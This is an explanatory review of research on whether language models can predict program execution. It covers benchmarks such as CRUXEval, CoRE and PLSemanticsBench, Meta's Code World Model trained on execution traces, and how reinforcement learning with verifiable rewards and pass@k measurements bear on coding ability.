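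Spiess and colleagues did not test for memorisation, and one of their results does not fully fit that explanation. When they added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the new ones. The added instructions did not change the functions or inputs, so a model that had memorised the outputs should still have reproduced most of them. GPT-5.2 may have memorised the questions along with the exact wording of the published prompt, or the first run may have differed from the others in some unrecorded setting. Repeating all the runs at several fixed reasoning levels would help distinguish these explanations. For now, GPT-5.2's results show that a near-perfect CRUXEval score can be misleading, but they are poor evidence of how well the model can execute code.

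### New names, errors and longer runs

Spiess and colleagues took the new variable names from popular Python projects, so they were common words unrelated to the function. A model that relied on names to guess a function's purpose would do much worse with these replacements. Most models' scores fell by only a few points, which suggests they relied mainly on the operations.

Changes to the code's structure had a similar or larger effect. The researchers turned `for` loops into `while` loops, swapped the two sides of some operations and inserted lines that never run. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99% to 96% and GPT-5 Nano from 97% to 88%. The 14-billion-parameter Nemotron, an open model that NVIDIA trained to reason about code, fell by almost 11 points, compared with only about 2 points after renaming.

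Some of the altered inputs made a function stop with an error (an "exception" in Python), for instance because it looked for the fifth item of a three-item list. With CRUXEval's standard prompt, which is written for predicting output values and doesn't mention exceptions, GPT-5 Nano named the right exception 72% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 49% and GPT-5.2 15%. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about exceptions, the scores rose to 88%, 98% and 81%. So the models could usually predict that the code would fail, and the low scores were mostly due to the prompt.

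On inputs that ran normally, a version of the improved prompt that also told models to track types lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 81% to 76%. With this version, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted exceptions in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

Spiess and colleagues also compared runs by the number of decisions in their loops. Average accuracy across the 14 models was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with more than 27. This is consistent with models executing programs step by step and occasionally making a mistake, though programs with many decisions may be harder in other ways too. Gemini 3 Pro didn't show this decline, but it made so few mistakes that these short functions may have been too easy to reveal one.

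### Values along the way

A correct output doesn't prove that a model followed the steps leading to it, so *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also tests models on intermediate values. It uses 255 solutions to 60 programming problems, all written by language models, with about four solutions per problem that work in different ways. Its strict score gives credit for a problem only if a model predicts the output correctly for every solution and every test input.

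The questions about intermediate values resemble this one. A loop goes through a list, and each pass after the first carries out this line:

`arr[i] = (arr[i] * factor + arr[i-1]) % 10`

If the list is [1, 5, 9] and `factor` is 2, the second pass stores 1, because 5 × 2 + 1 is 11 and `% 10` takes the remainder after dividing by 10.

When GPT-5 had to answer directly, its strict score on outputs was 85%, but it got only 19% of the intermediate values right. Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and conclude that models reach correct outputs through shortcuts. With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-5's score on intermediate values rose to 65%.

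The other models' results make this conclusion doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 68% of the intermediate values right when it answered directly, but its strict output score was only 56%. It would be odd for a model that is worse at predicting outputs to be so much better at following the steps. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, which scored even lower on intermediate values, may have handled the direct prompt badly, for example by giving answers in a form the graders couldn't use.

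With a chain of thought, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on questions about intermediate values, even though their strict output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. The scores may be so close because flaws in the questions kept the stronger models from scoring higher. Language models wrote the questions and people checked them, but some might still be ambiguous or have wrong reference answers.

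CoRE's comparison of different solutions to the same problem is more informative. DeepSeek-R1, when answering directly, averaged 84% across the solutions but scored only 33% on the strict measure. Models also tended to do best on code written by models from the same developer. OpenAI's models, for example, averaged 98% on such code. A familiar style apparently makes a program's behavior easier to predict even when the computation is the same.

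### Longer runs of real programs

Chen and colleagues tested newer models on larger programs, mostly from programming contests. Their 400 cases come from 371 programs in Python and C++. For each case, they asked for the program's final output on two inputs, one that led to a short run and one that led to a longer run. They also asked for the values of selected variables at two points in the longer run, inside a loop and just after it. The models could not use tools or run the code.

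In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones and adds to a running total after each character. The short input, 00110, gives a total of 9. The long input, 01 repeated to a length of 1,002 characters, gives a total of 251,502. The questions about state cover the total and two other variables, after 501 passes through the loop and at its end.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All the models except the one in the last row used a high level of reasoning.

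| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

Longer runs were clearly harder to predict. Across all the models and settings, Chen and colleagues compared 2,397 pairs of answers, each about a shorter and a longer run of the same Python program. The model was right only on the shorter run in 528 pairs and only on the longer run in 147.

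Models may make more mistakes on longer runs for reasons other than length itself, because longer inputs also lead to larger numbers, longer answers and different branches of the program. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the model, the type of question, the source of the program and the amount of data it held in memory, the odds of a mistake rose by only about 5% each time the run doubled in length. That estimate was also compatible with no effect.

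A model doesn't always need to carry out every step. In the example with zeros and ones, every 1 adds 2 to the total, while successive zeros add 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000. A model that spots the pattern can add 2 × 501 for the ones and 250,500 for the zeros to get 251,502, without updating the variables 1,002 times. It has still worked out what the program does, perhaps better than a model that goes through the loop step by step.

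Shortcuts like this might help to explain the lower scores on the state questions. GPT-5.6 Sol did 11.5 points worse on values from the middle of the longer run than on its final output, although reaching the middle takes fewer steps. Someone who recognises a standard algorithm may know its result without knowing what its variables contain halfway through. But the state questions also require several values at once, in a fixed format, and use a modified version of the program. Chen and colleagues say their results can't separate these causes.

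The hardest cases came from NetworkX, a widely used Python library for analysing networks. The researchers asked 120 questions about how one of its routines runs on 30 inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol with a high level of reasoning answered six correctly, and none of the other settings answered any correctly. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result shows that models can do well on short functions and still fail on nearly every question about code that programmers use.

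### Exchanging plus and minus

Programs in all these tests follow the usual rules of Python or C++, which models have seen applied in a huge amount of text. The altered rules that Thimmaiah and colleagues supplied contradict that experience. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, swaps comparisons as well as arithmetic operators. Take this program, without its declarations:

`a = 8; b = 2; if (a > b) { c = a + b; } else { c = a * b; }`

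Under the ordinary rules, the program takes the first branch because 8 is greater than 2, and it sets c to 10. The swapped rules exchange plus with minus, times with divide, and "greater than" with "less than". The condition now tests whether 8 is less than 2, which is false, so the program takes the second branch, where `a * b` means 8 divided by 2, and sets c to 4. A model that swaps the arithmetic but not the comparison wrongly gets 6, and one that swaps only the comparison wrongly gets 16.

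Thimmaiah and colleagues seem to have rewritten the benchmark's programs to match the new rules, putting a minus sign wherever the original program added. They describe the programs as unchanged in one place and as transformed in another. But the worked example in their prompt combines 10 and 23 to get 33 whichever rules apply, which makes sense only if the symbol in it always means addition. If so, the models saw a swapped operator applied correctly just before they had to apply one themselves.

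The benchmark covers four ordinary models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5) and seven reasoning models (o3-mini, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, QwQ 32B and three Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its R1 model). The table shows the percentage of the 162 short programs for which some of these models predicted all the final values correctly under the small-step rules, the finer of the two sets.

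| Model | No rules supplied | Ordinary rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 68 | 65 | 27 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chain of thought | 81 | 69 | 33 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 77 | 3 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

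Thimmaiah and colleagues sum up the effect as drops of as much as 40 to 60 points, but several models fell further, including QwQ, which lost 91 points, and DeepSeek's Qwen 32B, which lost 92. Without a chain of thought, the four ordinary models scored between 24% and 33% under the ordinary rules, so their scores could not fall as far. After the swap they scored between 4% and 6%.

Reasoning models generally did better, and most of them also improved when given the ordinary rules. Non-reasoning models usually did worse with the rules than without them, perhaps because many pages of formal notation interfered with processing a program they could already interpret. The results for QwQ and the DeepSeek models show that not all reasoning models could handle the swap.

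The notation made a surprisingly large difference. After the swap, QwQ scored 71% with coarser rules, which have fewer intermediate steps, and 7% with finer ones. o3-mini did better with the finer rules, scoring 63% compared with 41%. These gaps suggest that whether a model can follow swapped rules depends partly on how the rules are written.

Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar symbols caused trouble only because models split rare characters into many tokens. They gave GPT-4o-mini other symbols that each took up a single token, and its already low scores fell by another 1 to 3 points, so the splitting was not the main problem.

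### Choosing a rule and following all of them

Another task separates choosing rules from tracking values. Thimmaiah and colleagues gave models a single statement and the values of its variables, and asked which numbered rules apply and in what order. The swap reduced accuracy much less on this task. With the coarser rules, the accuracy of DeepSeek's Qwen 32B fell from 79% to 66% here, compared with a fall from 93% to 21% on final values.

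So the model could often find the right rule but did not use it when it ran the whole program. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can sometimes find a rule by matching the symbol in the statement with the symbol in the rule, regardless of what the rule does.

In the most demanding task, models had to write out the entire trace, with every rule and all the variables' values after each step. Only four of the eleven models got any traces completely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting 32% right under the ordinary rules and 35% under each of the two changed sets. Since it did no worse under the changed rules, its failures here can't be due to a habit of reading the symbols in the usual way.

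A single error also makes the whole answer wrong, and a typical trace of these programs has about 20 steps. If errors were independent, a model that got 95% of steps right would complete only about 36% of such traces without an error. A model that scores 35% could therefore be executing most steps correctly but usually making a mistake before the trace ends.

Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini did much worse on the long machine-generated programs, even when it had to give only the final values. It scored 55% with the ordinary rules and 17% with the swapped ones. Failure was most often associated with deeply nested loops in the short programs, and with the length of the run and the number of assignments executed in the machine-generated ones.

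### Will the program stop with an error?

In Marinov and colleagues' simpler test, models only say whether a program runs or which rule it breaks. To build the test, they took 491 working programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each. One uses a variable that doesn't exist, one divides by zero, and one takes a remainder after division by zero. The other two put a loop-control statement, `break` in one and `continue` in the other, outside any loop.

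The tests covered nine open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best, again DeepSeek's Qwen 32B, scored 98% to 99% on short programs under the ordinary rules, depending on the notation. Its score fell to between 71% and 77% when the operators swapped meanings, and to between 88% and 98% with unfamiliar symbols.

For most of the other models, unfamiliar symbols were harder than swapped meanings. The median drop was 32 points with unfamiliar symbols and 19 with the swap. Thimmaiah and colleagues found the reverse, and the choice of errors probably explains much of the difference. The swap doesn't change `break`, `continue` or the remainder operator, so only division by zero looks different among the five errors. The unfamiliar symbols replace all of these, and the models had particular trouble with the symbols for `break` and `continue`.

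Division by zero also shows how the swap misleads a model. If a faulty program contains `3045 / 0`, the swapped version contains `3045 * 0`, because the multiplication sign now means division. Under the usual meaning of `*`, this expression equals zero and causes no error. Division by zero makes up one sixth of the test, so a model that missed every case would lose about 17 points. The stronger models lost between 18 and 27 points, about what they would lose by missing nearly all these cases and making some other mistakes.

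This is consistent with the errors the researchers found in the three best models. On short programs, two of them most often failed by declaring a faulty program valid. Other mistakes were clerical. In one five-line program, DeepSeek's Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, which counted as a wrong answer.

### Missing knowledge or strong habit

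Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on associations from pretraining instead of applying the rules they are given. A model that does this can still know how to execute programs, since o3-mini got a perfect score under the ordinary rules. QwQ got 98% right under those rules and 86% with unfamiliar symbols, whose meanings it could only have learned from the supplied rules. QwQ could therefore follow new rules, but it failed when a rule gave a new meaning to a symbol it already knew.

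People have similar difficulties. In the Stroop test, they see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so automatic that they slow down and make more mistakes. A programmer who had used the plus sign for twenty years would no doubt make mistakes too if told that it now meant subtraction.

But people usually get the Stroop test right, and occasional slips would not produce scores as low as 3%. If each program carried out ten operations with swapped meanings, someone who slipped on one operation in ten would still get 35% of the programs right. To score 3%, they would have to slip on about three in ten, or ignore the new rules on most programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how well programmers would do with the same rules and enough time, but they would probably do much better than 3%, because they could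 check each operation against the rules before writing down its result.

Most plausibly, many of these models had learned to execute programs but had tied what they learned closely to particular symbols. This does little harm in everyday programming, where operators usually have their standard meanings. It can matter when programmers redefine operators, which Python and several other languages allow. Thimmaiah and colleagues describe a Python class whose plus sign subtracts, so that adding an object with the value 3 to one with the value 10 gives 7. Programmers avoid such definitions because they also mislead people reading the code.

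Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% to 98% after the swap, so a language model can overcome the habit, at least in short programs. Only Chen and colleagues tested the most recent models in these studies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and their test uses the ordinary rules. None of the studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in September 2026.

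## Training on execution traces: Meta's Code World Model

Researchers can supply the results of running code, which source files leave out. They run many programs, record the values of the variables at each line, and train a model on these records as text. The model still learns by next-token prediction, but many of the tokens are now results that a reader of the source code would have to work out.

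Meta used execution traces on a large scale to train Code World Model (CWM), a language model it released in September 2025. In machine learning, a world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action. For CWM, the actions are lines of code, and the environment is mainly the Python interpreter, the program that runs them.

### Earlier attempts

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained neural networks to predict the output of short, restricted programs. In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues had models write out each variable's value after every line of a program, then give the result. They called this record a scratchpad, and it worked better than asking for the result directly. NExT, a 2024 method, instead put execution traces into the model's input to help it repair faulty programs.

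Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*. They traced about 300,000 Python functions, with an average of six inputs each, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the traces. The model got 80% of CRUXEval's questions right when it wrote out a compact trace, which lists only the variables that change. A version trained to state the output directly got 49%.

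They also mixed traces into ordinary fine-tuning data to see whether models would write better programs. The best mixture raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, from 56.7% to 58.5%, or three more problems solved. Another trace format lowered the score to 53.7%. They concluded that the traces had no clear benefit.

### How Meta recorded the runs

To make training data for CWM, a model with 32 billion parameters, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) collected Python functions from online sources and generated inputs for them, partly at random and partly by prompting Llama 3 70B. They ran the functions and recorded the local variables at each line, which produced traces of more than 120 million functions. They also added traces of contest solutions and of the tests in more than 21,000 copies of software projects.

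Suppose a function `f` doubles its input `a`, stores the result as `y`, sets `a` to `y - 1` and returns `a`. Apart from the markers that separate its parts, the trace of `f(3)` looks like this:

| Local variables before the line runs | Line |
|---|---|
| `{"a": "3"}` | `def f(a):` |
| `{"a": ".."}` | `y = a * 2` |
| `{"a": "..", "y": "6"}` | `a = y - 1` |
| `{"a": "5", "y": ".."}` | `return a` |
| returned value: `"5"` | |

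Two dots mean a value has not changed. The source code comes first, and the model learns to predict the trace that follows, so the loss now covers the tokens 6 and 5. The model also has to predict which line runs next, so in a program with loops and branches it has to work out whether each condition is true.

Copet and colleagues also collected data from agents, which are language models that issue commands to a computer and read the output. Each agent worked in a copy of a real software project, where it could edit files and run tests. In 55% of cases, its task was to fix a fault reported on GitHub. In the rest, it had to fix a fault the researchers had inserted, for example by swapping two variables or deleting a return statement. The researchers gathered 3 million records of these attempts and kept the failed ones, because those also show how a computer responds to commands.

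Meta introduced the traces and the agent data in mid-training, after 8 trillion tokens of general pretraining. These data made up 30% of the 5 trillion mid-training tokens.

### What the traces changed

CWM's training combined so many ingredients that we can't tell from its scores what the traces contributed. Copet and colleagues therefore ran an ablation, which compares models trained with and without particular ingredients. They pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then trained four versions of it for another trillion tokens each, on different mixtures of data. One version's mixture had none of the datasets under study. The others added, in turn, records of pull requests (changes that programmers had proposed to projects on GitHub), execution traces and agent data.

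Scores in the table are percentages. CRUXEval also includes questions where the model must find an input that would produce a given output. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported faults in real Python projects for models to fix, and its scores are for the models after fine-tuning.

| Datasets added | CRUXEval, outputs | CRUXEval, inputs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
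| Pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Pull requests, traces and agent data | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Training on execution traces raised the output prediction score by 29 points but barely changed the repair score, which fell from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one fault in 500. Training on agent data raised the repair score by 3.7 points and hardly changed output prediction.

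The model trained without traces correctly predicted the output of fewer than half of CRUXEval's short functions, despite training on 7 trillion tokens that included a great deal of code. This is good evidence that training on ordinary code left much of the skill unlearned, at least in a model of this size. It fits the argument that training on prediction rewards computation only where the text includes the result.

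However, CRUXEval is a favourable test for traces, because its functions and inputs are much like most of those that Meta traced. The traces also taught the model to write out every step. The finished CWM got 88% of the questions right when it wrote a full trace, but only 58% when it had to give the returned value immediately in the same format. It got 67% when it answered the usual form of the question directly. Much of what a model learns from traces may therefore be a procedure it has to write out.

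The flat repair score suggests that poor simulation did not limit how many faults the 8-billion-parameter model could fix. An agent can run a program to find out what it does instead of simulating it. It also has to find the relevant code in a large project, decide what the correct behaviour would be and use its tools properly, and traces of short functions don't teach these skills.

Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with and without 80 million prose descriptions of program runs. The descriptions raised its CRUXEval score from 48.5% to 75.5% but changed its scores on three tests of writing programs by less than one point. This result and the small effects that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found make it unlikely that the flat repair score was peculiar to Meta's ablation. *Debugging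 code world models* credits training on traces with substantial gains on software engineering benchmarks, but in Meta's ablation those gains came from pull requests and agent data.

It is less clear why agent data helped. Each record contains an agent's commands and the computer's responses. CWM learned to predict both, although the researchers excluded half of the responses from the loss because they were repetitive. The model may have learned what commands do, as the term "world model" suggests, or it may have learned to imitate the larger models that wrote the commands, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 235B. Training one version only on the commands and another only on the responses would help separate these explanations.

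### What one ablation cannot settle

When a model fixes about 18% of 500 faults, chance can easily move its score by three points either way. The test could therefore have missed a small benefit from traces, and it gives only moderate support for the benefit of agent data. All four versions trained on the same number of tokens, so the traces replaced other data. An unchanged score may mean only that the traces were as useful for repairs as the data they replaced.

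Copet and colleagues did not report a version with traces alone, or one with agent data but no traces, so we can't tell from the table whether the agent data would have been less useful without the traces. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) uses a tighter control for C programs, comparing models trained on traces with models trained on the same 3,208 source files without them.

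The ablation's most important limit is that it stopped before reinforcement learning. CWM initially fixed hardly any faults because it made mistakes in the format of its commands. Its developers collected successful, correctly formatted repairs from trial runs of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the model on them, which brought its repair score to 30% in the first round and 43% after the third. After the main stage of reinforcement learning, the finished model fixed 53.9% of faults with a single attempt at each. A better understanding of execution may not raise a model's repair score if the model still has trouble using its tools.

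Copet and colleagues expect world modelling to help during reinforcement learning, because a model that can already predict how its environment behaves mainly has to learn which actions earn rewards. To test this, they would have to give the same reinforcement learning to a model that hadn't been trained on traces. Results from the 8-billion-parameter models also can't establish whether a much larger model would need traces or make better use of them.

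### Where the simulation breaks down

CWM simulates short functions well. On CRUXEval, 97% of the program states and 97% of the next lines it predicted were exactly right. But one mistake can lead to errors in the rest of a trace, which helps explain why only 88% of its final outputs were correct.

Learning how individual runs unfold doesn't necessarily help a model answer questions about all possible runs. Copet and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a program stops on every input, using 230 short programs, half of which run forever on some input. Always answering that the program stops would score 50%. When they could reason at length, CWM and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B both scored 94%. With a short chain of thought, CWM scored only 55%, while Qwen3 32B scored 68%.

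*Debugging code world models* finds that strings, which are pieces of text, make up 46% of the correct outputs on CRUXEval but account for 73% of CWM's wrong answers. To separate the type of data from the structure of the program, the paper also tests CWM on simple functions nested inside one another, each working on the result of the last. With five functions, CWM got every question right for seven other types of data, including numbers, lists and single characters. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five.

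Independent errors on each function can't explain this decline. CWM handled the string functions well individually, with an average accuracy of 95%. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 79% right with five functions. The comparison with other types is less reliable, because each type had only ten questions and operations on true-or-false values may be easier than rearranging text.

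The study attributes the failures to the way models divide text into tokens. The same characters can become different tokens depending on the characters around them. For example, `-.` is a single token by itself, but that token does not appear when `a-.-.b` is tokenized. A model asked to split the longer string at `-.` therefore can't look for a matching token. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also found that most of their models' errors on CRUXEval involved string operations, especially picking out characters by position. This makes tokenization a plausible cause, but training a similar model that reads text one character at a time would be a firmer test.

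Long runs cause a different problem, because CWM writes at least one entry for every line that runs. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it ran out of tokens on 0.8% of CRUXEval's questions and 4.1% of the HumanEval-based questions. This accounted for almost half of its failures on the HumanEval-based questions, even though the programs were short.

*Debugging code world models* also tested CWM on programs that repeatedly rearrange the values of five variables. CWM's accuracy collapsed on programs with more than 64 steps, usually because it wrote down the wrong next command. The state it then predicted was often right for that wrong command. When CWM was given the correct command at each step and only had to work out the new values, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. If errors were independent, that would mean it got about 99.9% of the steps right.

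This is compatible with the theoretical limits on transformers, because CWM writes down the complete state after each step. But it doesn't show that CWM can run long programs reliably. Finding the next command is part of executing a program, and here CWM only had to keep its place in a list of similar lines. In a program with branches, CWM would also have to determine which line comes next.

One way to save space is to discard the history. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a version of their model to update a single record of the current state, which includes a count of the passes through each loop. On a program that simulates a four-bit counter, this model made 14,055 correct predictions in a row and gave the right final answer, but it failed on a slightly smaller input. It also did worse on the short functions in CRUXEval than models that kept the full history.

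### Training a model to check its own solutions

Maimon and colleagues tried to make simulation useful for solving contest problems. They had Qwen3 32B turn recorded traces into prose explanations, which are closer to the way models reason and can summarise a repetitive loop in one sentence. They discarded explanations that ended with the wrong output, but this does not catch every mistake in the intermediate steps. One of their published examples describes a value as increasing by 1 at each step, although it stays at 1 throughout.

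After fine-tuning on these explanations, they used output prediction as a reinforcement learning task. The model received a program and an input and reasoned about what the program would print. A correct prediction scored +1 and a wrong one −1. The roughly 143,000 training examples came from solutions that language models had written for contest problems.

They tested a version of CWM before and after this stage. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 90% on programs for problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and from 38% to 89% on programs from another collection, CodeContests. Even with ten attempts at each LiveCodeBench question, the earlier version gave at least one correct answer only 62% of the time. Meta's original release of CWM, which had been through reinforcement learning on other tasks, scored 60% on LiveCodeBench and 69% on CodeContests.

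Reinforcement learning also seems to have made the traces less important. Maimon and colleagues gave the same training to a version of Qwen2.5 7B that had not seen the prose traces, and it scored 76% on the LiveCodeBench programs, compared with 80% for the version that had. The gap was larger for the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 57% without the traces and 66% with them. So models can learn much of this skill by practising with their answers checked automatically, but traces still help, especially when the model is small.

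The researchers then had each model write several solutions to a problem, predict what each solution would print on the example tests, and submit the one that seemed to pass the most tests. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points. The example tests were in the problem statement, so the models could have checked their work against them while writing, but apparently they often did not.

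In another setup, a model could revise its solution after simulating the tests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by three versions of CWM, all further trained with reinforcement learning on contest problems.

| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no revision | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Revision after simulated tests | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Revision after real tests | 65.3 | 63.8 |

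Simulation gave roughly half the improvement that running the tests did. Part of this gain may come from training the models to revise their work using real test results. When Maimon and colleagues tried the same procedure on the original CWM and Qwen3 32B, neither of which had this training, both did worse. Their predictions were often wrong, and they tended to ignore the feedback. Even with training, revision on CodeContests turned 5% of the model's initial solutions from right to wrong, while turning 10% from wrong to right.

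### Simulating a program or running it

For programs like these, running the code is clearly better because it gives the exact output and takes far less computation. On CRUXEval, CWM's traces take about 23 tokens per executed line, so its maximum context of about 131,000 tokens would hold fewer than 6,000 executed lines. An ordinary computer can run that many simple lines of Python in a few milliseconds. Simulation is also weak at large multiplications and logarithms, which a computer does easily. Maimon and colleagues name this weakness as simulation's main limitation.

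Simulation is most useful for code that is difficult to run. A program may be unfinished, need software that isn't installed, or take too long. Maimon and colleagues mention a benchmark for machine learning agents on which a run can take nine hours. But they test only single-file contest solutions, which are among the easiest programs to run. A model could not write out a nine-hour run line by line. It would have to skip most of the steps or predict the result in some other way, and neither CWM's traces nor the contest experiments show whether it could.

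A model might also answer questions that you can't answer by running a program once. Copet and colleagues describe a "neural debugger" that could jump ahead to a later line or work out which input would lead to a given state. Four of CWM's developers pursued the idea in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026). The C traces come from symbolic execution, which replaces particular inputs with symbols, so it can describe many possible runs at once.

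Newer collections of traces also cover more languages. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) has 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 languages, about 7.4 billion tokens. It ran each program three times and kept only those whose traces were the same every time, which removed about 75% of the files, including those that produced no trace. This makes the training data consistent but leaves out programs whose results depend on the time, the network or another service. Simulation might be most useful for these programs because they are often hard to run in a test, yet a model trained on such traces will have seen few examples of them.

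## What reinforcement learning adds after pretraining

A model trained on execution traces still learns by predicting text that other programs produced. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own programs, and the results of running them determine its reward. RLVR clearly makes models more likely to write a correct program on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before.

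### One round of training

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. It writes a group of, say, eight programs, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities. The training system runs each program on a set of tests and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

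advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight programs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing program has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. Training adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the passing programs more likely and those of the failing programs less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how far one update can move the probabilities. The updated model then writes new programs for the next round.

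A rare success counts for more. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight pass. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is 90% for a problem the model solves 25% of the time, 15% for one it solves 2% of the time, and zero for one it never solves.

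Unlike next-token loss, this feedback depends on whether the program passes its tests. A program that loops over `range(1, n)` instead of `range(1, n + 1)` leaves out the last number and fails the tests. But it differs from a correct solution by only a few tokens, so a model that prefers it may have only a slightly higher loss. A correct program written in an unusual style might have a high loss and still earn the full reward. RLVR therefore ties the model's training to what its code does, a connection that Bender and Koller's Java learner lacked.

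However, reinforcement learning gives the model much less information than pretraining does. Next-token prediction provides a correct answer for every token, while a test suite provides one result for a program of perhaps hundreds of tokens. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in the program, including any useless lines in a program that passed. The model also isn't given the program's intermediate states, so it could learn to write programs that work without learning to simulate them.

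### What a hundred attempts can show

To find out whether training has given a model a new ability, researchers need to know what it could do before. A single attempt is a poor guide, because a model may be able to solve a problem but do so only occasionally. They therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

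pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice researchers don't know *p*. They draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With one correct attempt out of four, three of the six possible pairs lack it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

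*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after RLVR. The RLVR-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. At k = 128, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva mathematics problems before RLVR than after it.

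Suppose, for example, that a model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%, and that reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The model's average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, while its average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%.

The results on code followed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained on 12,000 programming problems, and DeepCoder-14B, then the strongest open coding model of this kind. They tested both models on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, and the smaller one on two other benchmarks as well. Code is a better test than mathematics in one respect, because a model can guess a number by luck but is very unlikely to guess a program that passes every test. However, neither starting model came straight from pretraining, since one had already learned to follow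 instructions and the other had learned from the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The comparison therefore measures what RLVR added to those models, and provides little evidence about what pretraining alone had taught them.

Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could solve almost all the problems the trained models could. For two competition problems, they measured the probability that the original model would generate the trained model's solutions, and found that it was high. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Two problems are too few to support such a general conclusion, which therefore depends mainly on the pass@k curves.

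### How solid the crossings are

A year and a half later, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) reanalysed curves of this kind. Estimates for neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so one unlucky problem can shift a whole stretch of a curve. Yang's test therefore requires good evidence that the trained model is ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. Only one of nine publicly available trained models met this standard, and only narrowly. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine. All four fell behind their starting models on the graph, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but chance could explain the result for three of them.

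The losses may be real despite these failures. Yang calculates that even with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, the test would detect the loss expected for one of the models only about a fifth of the time.

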